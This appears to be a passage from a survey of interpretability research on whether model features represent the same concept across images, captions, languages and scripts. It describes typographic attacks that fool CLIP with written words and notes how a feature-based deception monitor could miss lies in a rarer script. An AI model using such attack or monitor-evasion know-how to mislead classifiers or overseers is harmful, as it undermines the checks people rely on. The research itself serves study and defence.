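If a unit responds to both a pizza and the word "pizza", someone can activate it by writing the word on a picture of something else. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. In one example, CLIP's top label for a photograph of a chihuahua was "chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5 percent. After the researchers added the word "pizza" in eight places, "pizza" rose to 83.7 percent and "chihuahua" fell to 1.5 percent.

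They tested such attacks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The added text changed 7 to 8 percent of the pixels. The classifier chose a category using a weighted sum of CLIP's units.

| Added text | Target category | Photographs that CLIP moved to the target |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
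| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

These figures are not typical of all words, because the researchers searched for text-sensitive units and for category names that worked well as attacks. OpenAI also reports that photographs of handwritten labels can often cause CLIP to misclassify images.

The piggy-bank attack on CLIP works because the classifier treats evidence of a topic as evidence that a particular object is present. The unit behind the attack responds to dollar signs and also to the words "price" and "cheap", so "money" describes it better than "piggy bank". Another interpretation is that CLIP confuses a word with the thing it names, but this doesn't fit the examples, since dollar signs don't name a piggy bank and "meow" doesn't name a cat.

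A unit that responds to the word "pizza" on a photograph of a dog can still pass the invariance test used on human neurons. The Halle Berry neuron would presumably respond to the actress's name written across a picture of a dog. That response would not be a mistake, because the patient would know from other brain activity that they were looking at a dog and a name. Strict invariance makes a classifier more likely to mistake a word for the object it names. A strictly invariant unit responds identically to a pizza and to the word "pizza", so a classifier that relied on it alone could not tell them apart.

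It is harder to say whether CLIP as a whole can make the distinction. None of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is "a dog with a word written on it", so the classifier could not give a fully correct answer. In a second experiment, where a correct answer was available, the researchers showed CLIP colour words in mismatched colours, such as "green" in red letters, and had it classify the pictures by colour. People are slower and less accurate at this than with matching words (the Stroop effect), but CLIP had a very high error rate. This suggests that the confusion extends beyond single units, at least for colours.

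The attacks therefore suggest that these units are abstract, in the sense that they respond to very different forms of the same concept, but also that an active unit doesn't necessarily mean the thing is present. For example, a "weapon" unit used to detect weapons in photographs might also respond to a sign forbidding them.

### Pictures of a bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

CLIP is trained on pictures and captions together, which explains why its units connect the two. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reported such units in language models that were first trained only on text and then used to caption images.

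The best-known result of this kind comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of the model's middle layer. The largest had about 34 million features, one of which responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This feature also became active when the researchers gave Claude pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoders had learned only from Claude's activity on text.

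Two facts strengthen this evidence. Claude receives a written name as tokens, whereas CLIP's image encoder receives it as pixels, so the name and the picture have less in common in Claude's input. The autoencoder's training also included no pictures, so it could not have pushed the feature to respond to them. The link must come from Claude, which can process images and had presumably learned to relate them to words.

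However, the evidence covers very few features. Templeton and colleagues examined four in this part of their study: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. They chose these four because they were easy to interpret, and said the four were not representative of the features as a whole. About 65 percent of the largest autoencoder's features were inactive across a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving almost 12 million that could have been tested. Anthropic's announcement nevertheless described features for cities, people, chemical elements and scientific fields as responding to images as well as names.

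To measure specificity, the researchers took about 1,000 activations of each feature from the autoencoder's training text. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how well each passage matched the feature's description, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. All the passages that strongly activated a feature matched its description well. The bridge feature also activated, more weakly, on passages about similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

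None of these scores concerned images. The researchers showed examples of images that activated each feature strongly and weakly, but these don't establish how many photographs of the bridge the feature would miss, or how many pictures of other things would activate it. Matching the human experiments would have required testing several photographs of the bridge against other pictures. The most useful comparisons would be Lisbon's red suspension bridge, which looks similar, and Alcatraz, the nearby island prison, which is closely associated with the Golden Gate Bridge but looks nothing like it. The photographs would also have to exclude signs with the bridge's name, which Claude might otherwise read.

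The article *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the feature's name doesn't fit even for text, because most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the specificity scores. The strongest activations fit the label but the weaker ones often do not, as with CLIP's Trump unit, so "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature only above some threshold. Anthropic later showed that increasing the feature's activation turns Claude's replies towards the bridge, but this demonstrates the feature's effect on output, not what activates it.

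### The modality gap

Researchers can test many features at once with matched pairs, usually a photograph and its caption. If a feature represents dogs, it should respond to both a photograph of a dog and a caption that mentions one.

In CLIP and similar models, this comparison has to deal with the modality gap, which Liang and colleagues described in 2022. The embeddings of pictures lie in one region of the space and those of captions in another. Training does not have to close this gap, because a picture only needs to be closer to its own caption than to other captions. An invented example with three dimensions shows how a model can match pictures with captions while keeping them apart:

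| Input | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Caption "a dog" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Photograph of a cat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Caption "a cat" | 0 | 1 | −1 |

These models compare embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The photograph of the dog has a similarity of 0 with the caption "a dog" and −0.5 with "a cat", so the model chooses the right caption. But the photograph's similarity with the photograph of the cat is 0.5, higher than with its own caption.

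### One concept, two features

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions. For each feature i, they calculated a modality score:

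M_i = E_image[z_i] / (E_image[z_i] + E_text[z_i])

Here E_image[z_i] is the feature's average activation over all pictures, and E_text[z_i] is its average over all captions. A score of 1 means only pictures activate the feature, 0 means only captions do, and 0.5 means its average activation is the same for both.

In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. When the researchers gave more weight to features with higher average activation, almost all the weight fell on features that responded to only images or only text. The autoencoders had typically learned separate features for the same thing in pictures and in captions, a pattern known as the modality split.

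The modality score is an imperfect measure of invariance, so this apparent failure of the picture-and-name test is not conclusive. Captions leave out most of what a photograph contains. Suppose that ten photographs contain a chair and only two of their captions mention it. A strictly invariant chair feature, with an activation of 5 for every chair and every mention of one, would have a total activation of 50 for photographs and 10 for captions, giving a modality score of 0.83. A tolerant feature with an activation of 9 for a photograph of its concept and 1 for a caption mentioning it would score even higher, at 0.9, if the concept were equally common in both.

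A score of 0.5 can mislead too, because the pictures and captions don't have to share a concept. A feature that responded to pictures of dogs and captions about umpires could score 0.5. The score also classifies inputs by the encoder that processes them. CLIP's Spider-Man unit responds to a picture of the word "spider", but that picture would count as an image because it goes through the image encoder. Goh and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the modality split.

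Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed a second measure to find pairs of features that connect the two forms. The bridge score of features i and j is

B_ij = E[z_i(picture) · z_j(caption)] × cos(d_i, d_j)

E is the average over matched pairs, and d_i and d_j are the directions of the two features. The score is high when the directions are similar and one feature is active for a picture while the other is active for its caption. For example, a feature for surfboards in pictures had high scores with a cluster of features for related descriptions. By the human standard, these are separate units that each respond to one form, though they are related in the model.

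In the 2020 study by Rey and colleagues, most responses of human neurons to pictures of a person did not extend to the person's written name. A model feature that responds to pictures of dogs but not to the word "dog" is similarly limited and does not support a claim that a single unit represents dogs in every form.

### Whether the split lies in the model or the method

The invented embeddings above show how an autoencoder could create a split by itself. Dimension 1 separates dogs from cats perfectly, since it is 1 for the photograph and caption of a dog and 0 for those of a cat. An autoencoder could instead learn one feature for dogs, one for cats, one for pictures and one for captions. Each input would then activate two features. Training penalizes the sum of their activations, which would be 1 + 1 = 2.

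Alternatively, the autoencoder could learn a separate feature for each row of the table, such as "photograph of a dog". Each input would then activate only one feature, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41) if every feature's direction has a length of 1. Both solutions reconstruct the embeddings perfectly and use four features, but the second has the lower penalty. Training would therefore favour it, even though the model has a direction that represents dogs in both forms.

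Papadimitriou and colleagues also found evidence that the autoencoder can make a feature look specific to pictures or captions when the model's activity along that feature's direction hardly differs between them. They used each feature's direction as a classifier to distinguish pictures from captions. Many features were active almost only for one form, yet their accuracy was close to chance (50 percent), especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's rule of keeping only the strongest activations. For example, if a direction gives 5.2 for a picture of a dog and 4.8 for its caption, and an activation needs about 5 to be kept, the feature would respond to the picture but not the caption.

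However, an accuracy near 50 percent does not show that a direction has the same meaning in pictures and captions. Photographs often have blurred backgrounds, but captions seldom mention them, so a feature for blurred backgrounds would respond only to pictures. Its direction could still separate pictures from captions poorly, because most photographs lack a blurred background and would score about the same as captions.

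The split at least doesn't depend on a single training run. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder for SigLIP2 from five random starting points, the 512 features with the highest average activation were very similar each time, with a stability score of 0.92 out of 1. Across all 4,096 features, the score was only 0.16. Changing the training data from five pictures per caption to five captions per picture also left the most active features largely the same.

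Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split between image and text features comes mainly from the model. They trained one autoencoder on pictures and another on captions, so the two kinds of feature did not have to compete for space in the same autoencoder. They then looked for pairs of features, one from each autoencoder, that tended to be active for matching pictures and captions, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their directions. In four models, even the pairs with the most closely correlated activity usually had clearly different directions.

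This test could have matched the wrong features, so the researchers repeated it with 65 types of object that people had labelled in the COCO photographs. For each type, they chose the image feature that best identified pictures of it and the text feature that best identified captions mentioning it. The average distance between the two features' directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so the two directions are related but far from identical.

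Autoencoders vary between training runs, which could make two directions for the same concept look different. Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing autoencoders trained independently on the same kind of input, either images or text. Image–image and text–text pairs of features were closer together than image–text pairs, so random variation does not explain the whole distance. The modality gap alone probably doesn't explain it either, because an autoencoder trained only on images or only on captions can learn the constant difference between the two as part of its baseline. Its features then need only describe how one image, or one caption, differs from another.

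Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies different directions, but the proof depends on how they model the embeddings. They write a picture as x = Σ z_i φ_i and its caption as y = Σ z_i ψ_i, where z_i is the strength of concept i, and φ_i and ψ_i are its directions in pictures and captions. The average difference between pictures and captions is then Σ E[z_i](φ_i − ψ_i), which can be nonzero only if some of the directions differ. This model does not include a constant that separates all pictures from all captions. The invented embeddings have such a constant in dimension 3, so they have a modality gap even though their directions for dogs and cats are identical. The measured distances are therefore better evidence of different directions than the proof is.

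Image and text features may also differ because photographs and captions contain different information. A photograph of a dog usually also shows grass, a lead or a sofa, while a caption may mention only the dog. The best image feature for dogs may therefore include some of these surroundings, and its direction would differ from the text feature's even if the model represented dogs identically in both forms. Researchers could reduce this problem by using photographs of isolated objects and captions that contain only the object's name. The present evidence suggests that both the model and the method contribute to the split, and that researchers cannot separate their effects using the modality score alone.

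### Models that process pictures and words together

CLIP processes images and text in separate encoders and compares only their outputs. Other models convert an image into a series of tokens and process them in the same layers as words, which gives shared features more opportunity to form. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in one of these models, LLaVA 1.5, in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*.

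Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a model while the model described photographs. To find the text features for a concept, they asked the model a question such as "What is a clock?" without a picture. For the image features, they showed it a photograph of a clock and asked for a description, without mentioning a clock in the request. The most active 1 percent of features in each case overlapped substantially for nearly all the concepts they examined.

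This is weak evidence that pictures and words share features, because the researchers measured the image features while the model was writing its description. Both sets of features therefore came from the model producing English text about clocks, and the description may well have contained the word "clock". A better test would measure the features at the picture's tokens, before the model writes anything.

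The experiment also had no comparison with mismatched concepts, and Olson and colleagues describe its results as qualitative. Such a comparison matters because some features are probably active whenever the model explains something in English. Suppose the definition of a clock shares 60 of its 100 most active features with the description of a photographed clock, and 55 with the description of a photographed dog. Only the difference of five is evidence of a shared concept. The 2005 recordings used random groups of pictures for this kind of comparison.

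Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tested whether the pictures and words that activate a feature have the same meaning. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes pictures and words in the same layers. For each feature, they collected the parts of pictures and the caption words that activated it strongly. One AI model described the picture parts. Another summarized what the pictures had in common, summarized the words separately, and scored the two summaries for consistency.

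The study compared an ordinary autoencoder with a "structured" one, which groups neighbouring parts of a picture that the model treats as related. Its training penalizes a feature for responding to several groups and encourages parts of the same group to activate the same few features. In the table below, a feature is multimodal if it received both a picture summary and a word summary. The last column, the product of the two before it, is the share of all interpretable features that were both multimodal and consistent.

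| Layer | Autoencoder | Multimodal | Consistent, of the multimodal | Multimodal and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ordinary | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| 5 | Structured | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | Structured | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| 15 | Ordinary | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 15 | Structured | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | Ordinary | 66% | 31% | 20% |
| 20 | Structured | 55% | 32% | 18% |

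Most features in the ordinary autoencoder responded to both images and text, which seems to contradict the split in CLIP, but only about a third of these had consistent meanings. One feature in the structured autoencoder responded to pictures of pugs and the word "umpire", and another responded to pictures of city skylines and mentions of Pomeranians. A researcher who checked only whether both images and text activated a feature would count these as successes.

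Other features did better. One responded to images of dogs in settings from boats to living rooms and to the words "puppy" and "dog". Another responded to images of dogs with their tongues out and to text describing them. Both features are good candidates for a test with controls, such as wolves for the first and a person with their tongue out for the second.

Liao and colleagues emphasize that the structured autoencoder had a higher consistency rate in every layer. But a smaller share of its features were multimodal, and the share that were both multimodal and consistent was lower in three of the four layers. The structured training may have removed features that connected pictures and words correctly, or it may have added so many image features that the others became a smaller share of the total. We can't tell which from percentages alone.

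The consistency rate depends on the AI models' summaries. One feature's words were summarized as "Big Ben" and its pictures as "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". The feature may respond to any ornate clock tower, in which case the two meanings differ, or only to Big Ben, in which case the picture summary was just vague. Telling these apart would require pictures of other clock towers. The researchers also counted a feature as consistent if its score was above zero, and they did not report how often summaries from two unrelated features would pass, so the rate of one in three is hard to interpret.

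### Finding shared features or creating them

Some researchers respond to the modality split by changing the autoencoder's training. They add a term that rewards it for using the same feature for a picture and its caption. Lee and colleagues calculated what this costs when a concept has different directions in the two forms. If ρ is the cosine similarity between the directions, a single feature does best by pointing halfway between them, and the share of the concept's squared activity that it fails to reconstruct is

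(1 − ρ) / 2

The shared feature loses nothing if the directions are identical, but would lose about 26 percent at the measured average similarity of 0.489. Training keeps two separate features when the reward for sharing is small and merges them once that reward passes a threshold.

Lee and colleagues proposed keeping the autoencoders separate and matching their features afterwards. They first measured which image and text features tended to be active together, then renumbered the text features so that each had the same number as its best match. The renumbering left every direction unchanged. They trained all the versions on one collection of pictures and captions and tested them on others, using only the pattern of active features to find the caption for a picture or to classify it:

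| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Correct ImageNet category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder for both forms | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| The same, with an "Iso-Energy" reward for sharing | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| The same, with a "group-sparse" reward for sharing | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Separate autoencoders, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

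Renumbering alone raised the share of correct captions from 0 to 16 percent. CLIP must therefore have already contained the correspondence between image and text features, and it held for pictures that the researchers had not used for matching. But each match is still two features with different directions that share a number, rather than one unit that responds to both images and text.

Training that rewards sharing between images and text does produce single units that respond to both, but these are harder to interpret. The direction halfway between the image feature and the text feature for "dog" responds equally to a picture of a dog and to the word. With enough dimensions to keep other concepts out, it could pass even a test of strict invariance. But a researcher could construct such a direction for any two things, such as the image feature for pugs and the text feature for "umpire".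 A unit's response to two forms is therefore weak evidence about the model if the unit was rewarded in training for responding to both.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature has an advantage here because its autoencoder never processed a picture during training. Researchers could get some of the same protection for an autoencoder trained on both images and text by including pictures of dogs and captions about dogs in the training data, but leaving them out of the part of training that rewards shared features. If the word "dog" and the pictures still activated the same feature, the reward could not have linked them directly.

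Researchers could also train a second autoencoder on deliberately false pairs, such as pictures of pugs with captions about umpires, and compare how much squared activity is lost when the two directions in a pair are merged. If the directions for pugs and umpires are perpendicular, merging them would lose 50 percent, compared with about 26 percent for a typical true pair. The difference would measure how much of the agreement between pictures and words comes from the model.

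## Model features tested across languages

A sentence and its translation match more closely than a photograph and its caption, because a good translator keeps nearly all of the sentence's content. Such pairs are also plentiful. FLORES, which several of the studies below use, contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. If a feature represents dogs, it should be active on a sentence about a dog in English, French or Chinese, and inactive on unrelated sentences in those languages.

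### Counting shared features

The usual test compares the features active on a sentence with those active on its translation. The overlap is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. Suppose an English sentence about a doctor buying a small boat activates six features: "doctor", "buying", "boat", "small size", "end of sentence" and "English text". Its French translation activates "doctor", "buying", "boat", "end of sentence", "sailing" and "French text". There are eight different features in total, and four are active on both sentences, so the overlap is 4/8 = 0.50.

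An unrelated French sentence with six active features might share only the "end of sentence" feature with the English sentence, an overlap of 1/11 ≈ 0.09. Researchers need this baseline, as they did with the descriptions of clocks, because some features are active on almost any text. If ten such features were also active on all three sentences, the overlap with the English sentence would rise to 14/18 ≈ 0.78 for the translation and 11/21 ≈ 0.52 for the unrelated sentence.

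Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran this test on 300 sentences with Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models. Karne paired the English sentences with Russian translations of reworded versions, so the alphabet, language and wording all differed. The overlap averaged 0.39 across the model's layers, against 0.13 for unrelated Russian sentences. If both sentences in a pair activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 56 percent of them, and 0.13 means about 23 percent. Even rewording a sentence in English reduced the overlap to 0.63, so a score of 1 is not a realistic target for translations.

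Overlap is weak evidence about any one feature. It doesn't measure how strongly a feature responds, so a feature whose activation falls from 9 in English to 1 in Russian still counts as shared. It is also calculated over a whole set of features, so an average of 0.39 doesn't show which ones are shared.

### The opposite of "small"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the output of a model's layers from their input. They then drew a graph of the features that influenced the answer and grouped those with similar roles. Some groups represented the idea of an opposite or of smallness, and others represented the language of the prompt.

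Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified graph for all three. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages but influence the answer in only one or two.

The researchers next replaced one group at a time:

| Part of the task | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" features replaced with "synonym" features | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
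| Operand | "Small" features replaced with "hot" features | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features for the prompt's language replaced with those for another | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

The replacement features for the first two swaps came from English prompts, yet they also worked in French and Chinese. This is stronger evidence than overlap because it shows that later layers use the features in the same way in all three languages. But each swap changed a group of features, so the results do not show that any single feature represents "opposite". The synonym features also needed about six times their normal activation, although the answer changed at a similar level in each language, about four times normal.

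The researchers measured how common shared features are using paragraphs on many topics, which Claude had translated into French and Chinese. Features near the model's input and output were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were shared more often. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap between languages than a smaller model, and the increase was largest for pairs with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese. However, the researchers counted a feature as shared if it was active anywhere in both paragraphs, so it could have responded to "river" in English and to the word for "tax" in Chinese. The only control for such coincidences was a baseline of unrelated paragraphs.

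### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammatical concepts are useful for this test because linguists have already labelled them in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used labelled sentences in 23 languages to study concepts such as number, gender and tense. For each concept and language, they trained a classifier on activity from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B. They then found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each classifier.

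For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50 percent, meaning that two languages shared about 21 of their top 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The autoencoders learned mostly from English text, so the link between languages probably came from the models, as did the link between text and pictures in the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

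Comparing different concepts serves a similar purpose to comparing unrelated sentences. In the researchers' tests, two concepts shared 13.9 percent of their multilingual features on average, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6 percent. This may be because many languages express both in one word, such as the French "il". A feature for masculine singular pronouns would look like a gender feature in a test that never varied number.

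Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was influential in at least two languages, even two as similar as Spanish and Portuguese. Their ablation experiment is more convincing. Removing all the multilingual features reduced the performance of Llama-3's classifiers to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter that were influential in the most languages reduced it to 64 percent, so the classifiers relied mostly on a small set of widely shared features.

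A classifier can rely on information that the model does not use, so the researchers also changed single features while the model translated sentences. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation without affecting the other concepts. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough, and on more natural sentences the researchers had to adjust the strength of the change for each language. A feature can therefore have the same kind of effect in several languages but a stronger effect in some than in others.

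### Features for one language

Other features respond to a language itself. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) looked for these in ten languages. They scored each feature for each language by taking its average activation in that language and subtracting its average in the other nine. For most languages, one feature scored well above the rest. When they removed a language's top two features, the model's predictions worsened much more in that language than in the others.

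These features can also respond to words from other languages. The Spanish feature was nearly inactive on a French or Korean noun alone, but became more active when the noun ended a Spanish sentence. The increase was larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, perhaps because French is more similar to Spanish. In some layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so "French" was too narrow a label for it.

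Language-specific features are compatible with shared concepts. A model could represent a French sentence about a dog with one feature for dogs and another for French. Language-specific features would be evidence against a shared concept of dogs only if they included separate features for "dog in French" and "dog in English", like the separate picture and caption features in CLIP. Deng and colleagues' method would probably miss these, because a feature for dogs in French is inactive on most French text and so has a low average activation.

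### Shared spelling and loanwords

A feature can respond in two languages because the words look alike. For example, "hotel" has the same spelling in English, Spanish and German, so a feature that detects the token "hotel" would pass a translation test in those languages without representing the concept of a hotel. Comparing English with Chinese removes most shared spelling, but it also changes the vocabulary and grammar, so it would be hard to explain why a feature failed to respond in Chinese.

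Serbian allows a cleaner test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 sentences in both alphabets, which the Gemma models split into completely different tokens. Across five models, the same sentence in the two alphabets had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences, a difference that shared spelling cannot explain. From the smallest model to the largest, the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences. But the test covers only one language, so it does not show that the same features respond to other languages.

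Features chosen because they distinguish languages give the opposite result. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) identified the units most associated with Hindi in its native script, then repeated the search with the same text in Latin letters. The two sets had almost nothing in common. Across languages written in non-Latin scripts, the overlap was usually below 0.3, and the units for the romanised text hardly overlapped with those for English either. Many of these units would be better labelled "Hindi in its native script" than "Hindi". This is compatible with the Serbian result, which counted every active feature, including those for the sentence's content. Serbian readers also use both alphabets, whereas models probably see much less romanised Hindi.

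### When a single feature fails in a rarer language

Karne's larger study also tested individual features. It selected features that were active on both an English sentence and the reworded Russian translation, and whose automatic labels described content, such as "political leaders". It then measured how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
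|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, these features missed about a third of the Cyrillic Serbian sentences, although all of them had passed a test in two languages with different alphabets. The "political leaders" feature was active on a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu Jintao in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. If a deception feature behaved similarly, a monitor that relied on it could detect a lie in English but miss the same lie in Cyrillic Serbian.

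The gap between Serbian and the other two languages is partly due to Karne choosing features for their responses to English and Russian, which made them likely to respond to other versions in those languages too. This does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, since Karne used neither to select the features. If a feature doesn't respond, the model may still represent the concept. The feature's activation may have fallen just below the threshold, or a more general feature may have responded instead.

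Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English makes up 40 to 45 percent of web pages in a large public collection, Russian 6 to 7 percent and Serbian less than 0.3 percent, and most Serbian text uses the Latin alphabet. Miss rates are higher for the rarer kinds of text. Three languages are too few to establish the cause, but if this explanation is right, features should do even worse in rarer languages, which researchers could test.

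### Translation into English

A model trained mostly on English might convert other languages into English internally. A feature that responds to the English word "flower" would then respond to the French "fleur", because earlier layers had translated it. The feature would pass a translation test even between languages with different scripts.

Much of the evidence for this explanation comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activity of an earlier layer to find the word that activity makes most likely. In models trained mainly on English, such as Llama-2, the lens often produces English words from the middle layers even when neither the input nor the requested output is English. But the logit lens can only produce words from the model's vocabulary. If the model had a language-neutral direction for flowers, the lens would still show it as a word, probably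 "flower" because the training was mostly in English.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same model activity. The logit lens found much more English than a method that compared the activity with typical activity for each language, especially in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. Even the logit lens found less English in models with stronger multilingual ability. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) studied an audio model given only English recordings and prompts, and found that 52.6 percent of the top words in the middle layers were English and 38.5 percent were Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model converts everything into English.

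A more direct control is a model that has never learned English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the languages. The most evenly shared features were in the middle layers, as in their models whose training data included English. Such features can develop without English, though a model trained mostly on English may still rely on it.

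Like the modality score for pictures and captions, this score does not show whether a feature responds to the same meaning in each language. Harrasse and colleagues also traced the features behind individual predictions and found multilingual groups in the middle layers, but these examples came from models trained partly on English. The most useful next step would be to measure how much the active features overlap between a sentence and its translation in the model trained without English, using unrelated sentences as the baseline.

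In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated signals about the output language from signals about content. They chose sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They copied the activity at the prompt's last token from the successful translation into the failed one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activity from a successful translation of a different sentence.

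Copying layer 16 activity from a successful translation into English to a failed translation into another language usually switched the output to English. This happened whichever sentence the activity came from, so the signal cannot be an English translation of the sentence. The content began to matter one layer later. In a multiple-choice reading test, copying activity from the same question answered correctly in another language gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17, while copying from a different question left accuracy near chance. But the activity may have encoded only the letter of the correct answer, so the result does not show that the model represents the passage's meaning independently of language.

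Anthropic's researchers concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku's middle-layer features were multilingual but that English was the default output. For example, the shared features for producing "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations.

English words with two meanings would provide another test. French uses "banque" for a financial bank and "rive" for a river bank. If a model translated "rive" as "bank", a feature for financial banks might respond to "rive". If the feature responded to "banque" but not "rive", that would rule out word-for-word translation, though the model might still use context to choose the right English meaning.

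The controls rule out different explanations:

| Control | What a positive result rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in the same languages | A feature that is active on almost any text | Shared spelling, translation into English |
| The same words in another alphabet | A response to particular letters or tokens | A feature limited to that language |
| Languages with different scripts and few loanwords | Shared spelling | Translation into English |
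| A model trained without English | Translation into English | Translation into another training language |
| Words with two meanings in English but not in the other language | Word-for-word translation into English | Translation that takes account of context |

No study described here applied all five to the same feature.

### From "multilingual" to "language-independent"

A positive result applies to the languages and layers that researchers tested. Suppose a feature passes in every one of n languages chosen at random. At 95 percent confidence, the share of all languages in which it would fail could still be as high as

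1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a feature responds to a concept in every language of a random sample, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of all languages in which it fails is 63 percent for a sample of three languages and 12 percent for 23. Researchers would need to test 59 languages to bring this limit below 5 percent. Real samples support weaker conclusions, because researchers usually choose languages with plenty of text, and closely related languages provide partly the same evidence.

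Even a feature that responds in every language may depend on which languages the model learned. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. It aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. "Wedding dress" might be nearer to red in one model and nearer to white in another. The bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than those models differed from each other, so learning a second language had changed how the models represented English concepts.

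To call a deception feature language-independent, a researcher would have to set its activation threshold in one language and use the same threshold in all the others. The researcher should select the feature without using the test languages, which should include rare ones with their own scripts. In each language, the feature should activate on deception but not on honest error. Strict invariance would also require the strength of the response to vary across languages by no more than a small margin chosen in advance. For now, a feature's label should name the languages and layer tested, as in "grammatical gender in 15 languages, middle layer".

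## Model features tested with rewording, new contexts and counterexamples

A translation test checks whether a feature's label still fits in another language, but the label may already be wrong in English. A feature labelled "reasoning" might respond to the phrase "let's break this down", which appears in recipes as well as proofs. Researchers can find such errors by rewording the text, changing its context, or searching for inputs that contradict the label.

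### How features get their labels

A language model usually writes a feature's label after reading ten or twenty of the passages that activate the feature most. A model then uses the label to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature. The label's score measures how accurate these predictions are.

This procedure mostly finds cases that confirm the label. Suppose a feature responds to the word "lied". The passages that activate it most strongly all describe lies, so the language model labels it "deception". The scoring test mixes passages that activate the feature with random ones, which rarely involve deception, so the label scores almost perfectly. The label "the word 'lied'" would score just as well. A passage that describes deception without using the word "lied" would distinguish the two labels, but a random sample seldom contains one.

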